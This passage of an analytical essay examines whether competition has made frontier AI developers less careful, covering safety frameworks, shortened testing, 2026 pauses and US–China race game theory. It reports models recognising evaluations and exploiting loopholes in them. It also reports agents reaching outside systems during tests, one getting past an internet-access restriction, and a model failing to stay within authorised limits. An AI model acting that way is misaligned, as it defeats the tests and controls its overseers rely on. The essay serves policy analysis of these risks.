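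Airlines had competed before deregulation in 1978 too, but on service instead of price. More importantly, Congress left safety regulation as it was, as the Heritage Foundation's *What Deregulation Has Meant for Airline Safety* points out in its defense of deregulation. The Federal Aviation Administration even tightened the rules for small commuter airlines in 1978, and their passenger fatality rate then fell by more than half.

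Customers and investors also punished crashes, but not severely. Rose cites a study in which an airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3% on the first trading day after a fatal accident. After deregulation, travellers may also have avoided airlines that had crashes, mostly for about two months. Penalties this small seem unlikely to explain the safety record on their own, although nobody has cleanly separated their effect from the regulator's.

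### From proteins and planes to AI

In structural biology, as in frontier AI, a few teams work partly in secret, the first to finish gets most of the reward, and much of the harm from hasty work falls on other people. The findings apply best to precautions that take time and that outsiders can't easily see, such as longer testing before a release.

The size of the effect is a poor guide to how AI companies would behave, though. A low-quality protein structure wastes money until somebody redoes it, and scientists may rush partly because they know this. People who thought a mistake might be fatal could behave differently. The scientists were also deciding about their own projects, while a large AI company has lawyers, investors and safety staff who may restrain a hurried executive or add to the pressure.

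The airline record is more relevant to ordinary failures of AI products, which happen often and can usually be traced to a company by customers. It shows that companies can compete hard on price while a regulator holds safety steady. But American airlines need the regulator's approval to fly, and no American agency has to approve a frontier model before its developer releases it. The airline record therefore supports having such a regulator more than it supports relying on competition alone.

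None of this research involves a disaster that could happen only once and hurt everybody. Investigators study each plane crash, and there were enough crashes for Rose to compare one decade with another. If competition between AI companies doubled the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 2%, the chance of getting through ten years without one would fall only from about 90% to 82%, so a decade without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence about whether the risk had doubled. To learn how competition affects AI safety, researchers have to look at the precautions, much as Hill and Stein measured the quality of the structures instead of waiting for a drug to fail.

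## Has competition made AI companies less careful?

Outsiders can spot a weakened safety commitment more easily than a skipped safety test, because the leading AI companies publish their safety frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each state in theirs that their precautions may depend on what their rivals do.

### What the frameworks allow if a rival is careless

When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would do so only after confirming that the risks had really changed and judging that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

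A lot depends on what counts as a meaningful increase. Suppose criminals send 1,000 dangerous requests to a careful developer's model, which refuses 99% of them, and then take the refused requests to a rival's model, which refuses only 6%. About 941 requests succeed. If the careful developer relaxes its safeguards until its model refuses only 60%, about 964 succeed, which the developer could reasonably call a small increase. But if both models refused 99%, only about 20 would succeed. The developer's argument also depends on the two models being equally capable. If the rival's model were too weak to help with any of these requests, relaxing the safeguards would raise the number that succeed from 10 to 400.

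OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. An adjustment that caused many smaller harms could therefore meet the condition.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The older rule counted the risk that remained after safeguards, so it was less strict than it sounds. Fortune also reported that some experts commended OpenAI for publishing its policy voluntarily, while others objected to the clause on rivals.

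Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers took comparable steps. Google DeepMind's own decision to follow them might depend on whether others did.

Anthropic changed its policy the most. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". The table summarises the promises about competitors in Anthropic's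 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead" |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed those measures, and to delay until it can |
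| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| The race is close and a competitor is careless | No specific promise to delay |

The last row describes the situation in which people worry most about racing, and the leading American companies are only weeks apart. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader is most likely to lose its lead by taking precautions when that lead is small. Anthropic therefore still promises to delay only in the cases where delaying would least harm its competitive position.

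The first two promises also apply only to "highly capable" models. In version 3.0 these were models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In July 2026 Anthropic added that it would not consider this threshold crossed if progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that a steady trend is a reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate. AI could therefore be doing much of AI research before either promise takes effect.

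Anthropic clarified in April that it was still free to pause in other circumstances, and later versions of the policy add that it "would strongly consider" doing so. But a company is free to pause without a policy, and outsiders can't hold it to something it has only agreed to consider.

### Why Anthropic gave up its pledge

Anthropic's main reason for loosening its policy was a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards and the others kept going, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It was acting on what it expected rivals to do, as developers do in most of the models of racing.

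A second reason, which has less to do with rivals, is that Anthropic's old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that such a declaration could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A monopolist would have had a weaker incentive of this kind, because it would lose less by pausing.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. Commenters on the piece disagreed about whether Anthropic had ever promised this. Either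 way, a pledge that a company can cancel whenever it becomes burdensome is a statement of intent, which is useful but weaker than many readers had assumed.

Anthropic's promises can differ greatly from its recommendations. For AI that could help experts create new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, version 3.0 recommends security that can stop even well-funded, well-staffed attackers. For its own models, Anthropic promised to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses, and to study the most worrying threats.

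A company could break one of these promises without breaking the law. California requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish for the state, but both companies may address their legal duties in documents separate from these promises. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to cover the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework still contains the practices that go beyond them.

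### Less time for tests

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, before the company had close rivals. People familiar with the process told the newspaper that OpenAI was under pressure to release models quickly and keep its competitive edge. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

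This is close to a comparison of the same company with and without serious competition, and the result is what a critic of racing would expect. But other things changed too. A company that releases a model every few months has less to check each time, because each model resembles one it has already tested, and automated tests are faster. However, one person who tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into the work. Automated tests would have to be very good to find such capabilities in a few days.

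Companies have also published their safety documents late, or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025. About three weeks later, it published the model card, which reports the model's tests and limitations. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions*. OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. A late document doesn't prove that the company tested late, but it means outsiders can't check until people are already using the model.

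Anthropic has reported some lapses of its own. Anthropic (2026) found that, in the first year under its policy, it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had run some evaluations without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. The delay matters very little, but the missing techniques matter more because a test that fails to draw out a capability can make a dangerous model look safe.

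Testing has also become harder for reasons unrelated to haste. Bengio and colleagues report that models can recognise when they are being evaluated and increasingly exploit loopholes in the evaluations. A company that tested its models for as long in 2026 as in 2023 would therefore probably learn less.

### Models that outsiders haven't seen

Outside review of a company's strongest models often comes after the company has begun to use them internally. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the company has 30 days to publish a discussion of an internal model after deciding that the model poses significant risks beyond those of its public ones. Anthropic promises a full outside review only if its risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. The reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board does and have another 30 days to comment, so an internal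 model could do a lot of work before they finish.

During internal testing in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models reached outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An outside check shortly before public release would have come too late to prevent this. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had reached the systems of three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. The amount of testing alone is therefore not a good measure of a company's care, since these incidents happened during tests.

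OpenAI has since given outsiders earlier access. On 16 November it announced "embedded assessments", in which independent evaluators examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first groups. They work in a secure environment, under protocols that cover interviews with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Having assessors who can publish their findings is a real improvement, but OpenAI still decides whether to train or release a model.

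### Safeguards have grown, with exceptions

The evidence on safeguards is the most favourable to the companies. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead. A company whose computing power grew fourfold a year would need about seven weeks of growth to make up for this. A company that cared only about speed would be unlikely to accept that overhead.

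Developers have also restricted the models that are best at hacking. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, first to selected organisations and then more widely. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. Google limited early access to Gemini 4 Argon. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the company.

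However, Anthropic loosened a safeguard in May 2025. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model with the stricter "ASL-3" protections, it changed the security standard so that it no longer had to guard against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic called this a minor revision, arguing that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's restrictions, and that few employees were capable of such a theft. This may well be right, but because Anthropic dropped the requirement just before it would have had to meet it, outsiders can't be sure of its motives.

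OpenAI's framework had a different kind of gap. In 2025, the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized OpenAI for not yet having worked out how it would respond to "Critical" capabilities, its most dangerous category. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached that category for hacking. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had had more than a year to write detailed rules for this situation but had not finished them.

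### What the companies stopped in 2026

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning used to prepare its latest models for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, and restarted that run on 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

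OpenAI stopped much more in September. The company stopped a training run after an agent in it got past a restriction on its internet access, then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Inference means running a model, so the pause covered using the models as well as developing them. The same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

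In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the September pause had "a real competitive cost". They didn't say whether training had resumed, but outsiders were already testing GPT-6.2 Astra by then, so OpenAI must have resumed at least some work on its most capable models.

Also on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) from November to January. The table lists these decisions and a delay at Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg mentioned in September while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

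| When | What the company held back | Stated or reported reason | Had it gone ahead by early December? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: release of Mythos | Risk of misuse | Yes |
| August | OpenAI: some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | July incident and Astra's hacking ability | Yes |
| August | Anthropic: hacking evaluations and riskier training environments, for several weeks | Incidents during tests | Unclear |
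| Reported in September | Meta: release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear |
| September | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Incidents involving its agents | At least partly |
| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | No, though GPT-6.2 Astra followed |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Security and alignment | No, planned for January |

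Companies usually stopped training only after something had gone wrong, while they held back releases because of what a model could do or how it behaved in tests. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it, which is a reason to value tests. But before the summer, none of these companies had paused training in this way, even though their models were already getting much better at hacking.

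### A delay that outsiders can't check

Anthropic's November decision to stop training is the main exception, because the company says no incident prompted it. Amodei wrote that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before training the next generation. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier to safety projects. The delay went further than Anthropic's offer in June to slow down only if every rival did the same.

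At the recent rate of progress, scores on Epoch AI's index rise about 1.6 points in six weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI were level at the end of November, so with a six-week delay Anthropic could lose its share of first place without falling far behind. The effect could also be smaller, because a company can make up some of the time later, for example by shortening other stages of development.

Tech Trenches doubts that the delay deserves much credit. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company kept releasing products, including Claude Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, although a stock index added the company that day, which forced some funds to buy the stock.

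But Tech Trenches also supplies the best evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, among the risks that could slow it down relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Inventing a delay would have been dangerous, because a company can be sued for false statements in its prospectus. The threat of lawsuits gives shareholders some protection from false claims about safety, but it doesn't help a stranger harmed by the model, who still has to rely on general law that courts have hardly tested on frontier AI.

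The six weeks Anthropic spent protecting its model weights from theft served its own interests as well as the public's, because the weights are its most valuable property. The delay is therefore weaker evidence of self-sacrifice than a delay that would benefit only outsiders. It is still better evidence of care than a pause forced on a company by its own mistakes.

Anthropic has also begun an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. Some work is both safety and capabilities research, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better researcher. How much the rule slows Anthropic down will depend on how it classifies such work.

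### Would they have been more careful without rivals?

No one can observe how OpenAI would have developed the same models without competition from Anthropic and Google. A monopolist might have tested each model for six months, or it might have become complacent and set up its tests just as badly. The errors behind the summer's incidents are the kind that any large organisation makes, and nobody has shown that haste caused them.

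Many experts believe competition makes such errors more likely or more harmful. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of leading to a catastrophe if companies and governments added no new precautions. They thought practical precautions would lower this to 10% or less.

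A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion, and the second is a much lower bar. The definition the experts rated already assumed that a race raises the risk of unsafe releases, so their answers are better evidence of how bad they expect that effect to be than of whether it happens.

The evidence that competition weakened written promises is stronger than the evidence that it reduced testing time, because the companies themselves gave competition as a reason for changing their promises. OpenAI cited a careless rival as grounds for adjusting its requirements, and Anthropic cited other developers' behaviour as its main reason for dropping its pledge. The evidence on testing time comes mainly from one newspaper's sources and a comparison that has other possible explanations.

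In 2026 the companies were more cautious than their promises required. Anthropic postponed a major training run nine months after dropping its pledge to pause. OpenAI had reserved the right to respond to a careless competitor, yet it stopped much of its work without knowing what standards its rivals applied. These decisions count against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no company can risk slowing down alone. They fit better with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that a leader may lose little by slowing down for a while to see what its rival does.

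A company can be more careful than ever and still leave the public worse off, for example if it doubles its precautions while its models become four times as dangerous. The companies that paused in 2026 were working on models that could do far more damage than those of 2023. Outsiders have no good way to measure whether precautions kept up with the danger, partly because the companies hold most of the evidence.

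### The race to the top

Anthropic tells people who think it should not compete at all that a careful leader can raise everyone's standards, which it calls a "race to the top". The leader can show that a precaution is affordable, so that customers, employees and governments can ask its rivals why they don't take it too.

Some standards have spread in this way. Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Competition isn't the only reason, because governments also asked for frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them before the next summit, held in February 2025.

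Embedded evaluators are a clearer case of one company matching another's safeguards. When Amodei proposed them in September 2026, as part of his plan for pacing, Anthropic committed to having them whatever its rivals did. Altman promised to match the commitment, and OpenAI announced its first assessments nine weeks later. Anthropic's policy also includes a promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar.

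Standards in the same frameworks have also fallen. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, which was the strictest part of the document that others had imitated. OpenAI replaced its "medium risk" limit with a rule that left it more room to respond to rivals. Companies were more willing to copy the practice of having a framework than to keep the rules that might have stopped them from releasing a product.

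The commercial cost of each precaution probably explains much of this difference. A company can publish a policy or give evaluators a secure room without falling behind its rivals, and it gets public credit for doing so. If it forgoes a model that its rivals then release, it loses customers and may get no credit, because nobody sees the harm it prevented. A company that restricts access to hacking tools gives up some sales but can still sell the rest of the model, which may be why more than one developer has done it.

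The race to the top therefore looks strongest for visible precautions that require little time or money. Anthropic's six-week delay will test whether it can work for a more demanding one, since a rival that copied the delay would have to wait weeks to train its next model while the others carried on.

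## Are the United States and China in an arms race?

People who object to American companies pausing for longer than six weeks usually argue that China would use the time to overtake them. The two countries clearly compete over AI, but these critics also assume that each builds it because the other does, and that the country that falls behind will suffer badly.

### The case that they are racing

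In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should compete fiercely to build superintelligence before China. He thought the first country to build it could gain a decisive advantage over all the others. He also thought this approach would be safer. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he argued that a healthy lead would give America "room to maneuver", because it could give up part of the lead to make the technology safe. Washington could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

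Aschenbrenner predicts that the leader will slow down when the technology becomes dangerous, and that the country in second place will accept the leader's terms. Rendall and colleagues doubt both, because China might attack before America's lead became decisive, and the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what people want. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home. The leader would also have to know when its lead was long enough for it to slow down, and the people Qian asked in Washington couldn't say how long a lead it would need.

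American officials make a simpler case. Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect examples from both parties in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. The administration's AI Action Plan compares the contest to the space race. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has said that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere. In September 2026, Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They all predict that the winner will gain great power, but they don't say how long the advantage would last or what China could still do from second place.

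Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's words are better evidence of a race, because they came with orders to put AI into military systems. He said that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite pursue the goals people intend. Critics of racing fear almost exactly this kind of trading safety for speed.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

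In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang predict a standoff instead of a winner. They agree with Aschenbrenner that one country's superintelligence could threaten every other country's survival, so they expect rivals to stop anyone from building one alone. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they think countries would launch cyberattacks on a rival's data centres, or even bomb its computing and energy infrastructure. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

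Suppose, as an invented example, that a project to build superintelligence costs 100 and would be worth 400 if it succeeded. A government will not start the project if it expects its rival to disable it more than three times out of four. This threat is credible only if the rival is willing to attack. If the rival would lose 500 from the project's success, and an attack would work four times out of five, attacking would prevent an average loss of 400. The rival will therefore hold back if it expects to lose more than 400 from retaliation, and it could lose far more than that if the government has nuclear weapons.

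Rendall and colleagues find several weak points in the argument. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to stop it. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear power over computers that look harmless. Rendall and colleagues don't rule out such an attack, though, because the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

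The political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably destroy another country's nuclear forces in a first strike. His argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, a collection published by the research organisation RAND. Nobody can rehearse such an attack, and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons and keep its systems off networks. If Fearon is right, a country in second place would still be too dangerous to invade, so it would have less reason to race or to sabotage the leader. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thought its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless might still attack.

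Sabotage could also become routine without deterring anyone. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, first models the rivalry as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Adding "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first makes the model even less stable. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, whereas in Root's first model both countries carry it out. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rather have the two governments restrain themselves, reassure each other and make their societies more resilient.

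### The case that there is nothing to win

The law professors Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having but deny that anyone can win the race. They argue that a country could make a military lead permanent only by using it to conquer or cripple its rival, which would otherwise catch up, and that officials who want to do this should say so. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later.

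Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where a few producers have stayed ahead because they have factories and skills that nobody can copy from a paper. They think AI is different, since its advances spread through publications, online access to models and researchers who change jobs. But companies need the chips these machines print to train frontier models, so America's lead in AI depends partly on one of these lasting leads.

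The best argument that the race could have a permanent winner is that AI will improve itself. Arbel and Tokson reply that returns usually diminish, that hardware and electricity would become the bottleneck, and that rivals would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. The last point is incomplete, because a fixed delay leaves a rival further behind when progress is faster. A rival eight weeks behind has a quarter of the leader's capability if capability doubles every four weeks, but only 1/256 if it doubles every week. A delay that hardly matters today could therefore become decisive, provided that progress did speed up this much and that the leader could turn its capability into power before the rival reacted.

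An arms race can exist without a winner, as it did between Britain and Germany. Arbel and Tokson describe military AI as an "ongoing accumulation of dangerous capabilities", which could also describe an arms race. They make a good case that the contest is dangerous and shouldn't be treated as a sprint, but neither point proves that there is no arms race.

### What China seems to be competing for

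An arms race also requires both countries to be racing, and Rendall and colleagues find that China isn't obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Its August 2025 "AI Plus" plan to spread the use of AI has no target for reaching AGI first. According to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), American companies pursue the frontier with the best chips, while China tries to get its cheaper open models adopted around the world.

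China has had some success with its open models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites an estimate that they account for more than a third of enterprise use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash use the Chinese models.

China is far behind the United States in private investment and computing power, but this is weak evidence that it isn't racing. Private investment leaves out state funding, and American export controls limit how many advanced chips China can buy, so a government that badly wanted to win could be just as far behind on both. The lag of several months in China's best models would also fit either a country content to follow or one that is racing and losing.

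American and Chinese officials gave mixed signals in 2026. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said in September that China had "already rejected" slowing down, although he was arguing against American restraint. The same week Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said the need for cooperation was growing. According to The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, Xi stressed at that month's summit that both countries were responsible for keeping AI under human control, while Trump wanted to leave AI development largely as it was. Neither offered to limit the capability of his country's models.

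Their governments' actions are more informative, and some of them look like moves in an arms race. MacCarthy reports that American officials use export controls to decide which models companies may release and to whom, partly because they fear that Chinese attackers would use the models. China is moving towards keeping its own most capable models closed, out of a similar fear, and has told users to uninstall Anthropic's models. Rendall and colleagues argue that the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race are still missing. They also note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be unusual in an arms race.

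The public evidence points to a rivalry in which each government reacts to the other over chips, security and access to models, but it gives little support to the claim that Beijing is sprinting towards AGI. A secret Chinese project could exist, but one large enough to overtake the American companies would need an enormous number of chips, which are hard to hide and hard for China to get.

### Can talk of a race start one?

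Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that describing AI as a race could help start one. A government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to spend more and share less, and its rival can then cite this as proof of hostile intent. Scholars of international relations call this mechanism a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a possible "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it.

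*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Paraná, 2026) describes how this works with chips. American restrictions push China to become self-reliant, and Chinese advances then convince Washington that it needs more restrictions. The article appeared in Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, and Beijing benefits if readers blame the rivalry on American rhetoric. But American companies also have an interest in how the rivalry is described. Paraná notes that OpenAI has called AI a race that America "can and must win" while arguing for more infrastructure and favourable policies.

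Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). This may be true of superintelligence, but in 2017, years before ChatGPT made AGI a common subject in Washington, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

The effect of the rhetoric is also hard to separate from that of the policies that accompany it. Once the United States restricted chip exports in 2022, China had a reason to make its own advanced chips, whether or not American officials spoke of a "race". The rhetoric probably matters more inside the United States, where officials and lobbyists use it to argue against safety rules.

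### Would racing be rational?

Suppose the rivalry is real and both countries could build AGI. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, sets out the usual argument against stopping, which treats the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) concludes instead that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

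Martin and Kelly can't be right if the two states are playing a prisoner's dilemma once, because each state then does better by racing whatever the other does. For them to be right, the states must either be able to detect and respond to cheating or value the outcomes differently from players in that game. On cheating, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that limits on frontier development can be verified and audited. How the states value the outcomes depends mostly on whether they fear losing the race more than losing control of AI.

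In the example below, a state values winning at 10, losing at −10, and a joint pause at 0. If only one state races, there is a 20% chance that people lose control of AI. If both race, each hurries the other, so the chance rises to 30%, and each state is equally likely to win if people keep control. The columns differ only in how bad a state considers a loss of control. If a state values it at −60, for instance, the expected value of racing alone is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4.

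| What the states do | Losing control costs 10, the same as losing the race | Losing control costs 60 | Losing control costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This state races, its rival holds back | 6 | −4 | −12 |
| Both race | −3 | −18 | −30 |
| This state holds back, its rival races | −10 | −20 | −28 |
| Best choice | Race, whatever the rival does | Do what the rival does | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

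If a state thinks losing control would be no worse than losing the race, it is in a prisoner's dilemma. If it thinks losing control would be six times as bad, it is in a stag hunt and will hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same. At ten times as bad, it will hold back even if its rival races, because joining in would only add to the danger. With these numbers, the stag hunt begins at four times as bad and ends at eight. Martin and Kelly's conclusion clearly holds in the last column, and in the middle one if the states trust each other.

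Two governments can end up in a race even if they disagree about how bad these outcomes are, because one that takes the danger lightly is enough to start it. If one is in the first column and the other in the middle one, the first will race, and the second will then race too to avoid losing.

Fear of defeat also makes trust harder. In the middle column, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. If the penalty for losing the race were 100 instead of 10, it would have to be about 91% sure. This is close to what the Lowy Institute calls the "suicide region", in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but fear the other side's victory even more. The institute argues that racing is then rational, because everyone shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize. But the shared risk is also a reason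 to accept a joint halt, so the argument for racing works only for a government that expects its rival to continue anyway.

Boris Babic and Brian Wong argue in Fortune (2026) that the rivalry is a stag hunt. They say cooperation would, among other benefits, keep both countries from overestimating threats or using AI recklessly in a conflict. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, prefers the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The example becomes a game of chicken if a state racing alone runs a risk of only 10% and losing control is worth −60. Racing alone is then worth 3, but if the rival races, holding back (−15) is better than joining in (−18). Each state would try to convince the other that it will never stop, which makes an accident more likely.

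Some people neither think AI is dangerous nor favor restraint. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the race is a stag hunt, but its author admits in the comments that both states would prefer a race to a joint pause if the chance of disaster were very low and winning would do a state more good than losing would do it harm. An official who believes this isn't racing out of distrust, so a promise from Beijing wouldn't change his mind, though evidence that the technology is dangerous might.

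### A close race and a comfortable lead

In the example, the two states are equally likely to win. Suppose instead that one has an 80% chance of winning, and that losing control is only as bad as losing the race. If both race, the leader's expected payoff is 1.2, which is better than the 0 it gets from a joint pause, and the other state's is −7.2. The leader therefore no longer has a reason to pause, while its rival has more reason than before to want one.

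This supports one of Lawfare's arguments against the idea that America must win. The closer the contest, the more sense a truce makes for both sides, because neither can expect to gain much by continuing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close race was the most dangerous kind. Both can be true, because evenly matched countries face the most danger without an agreement and so have the most to gain from one.

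A leader might offer to freeze its lead instead of giving it up. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. If permanent second place were worth −8 to China, it would prefer the race at −7.2, even though it would probably lose. American officials who want a pause and a permanent lead may not be able to have both.

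### When a country that is behind gambles

Falling behind can make a country more cautious or more reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, presents a model in which laggards hold back if they are weak or only moderately hostile. A laggard is dangerous in this model if it is capable enough to have a chance of winning and hostile enough to take that chance.

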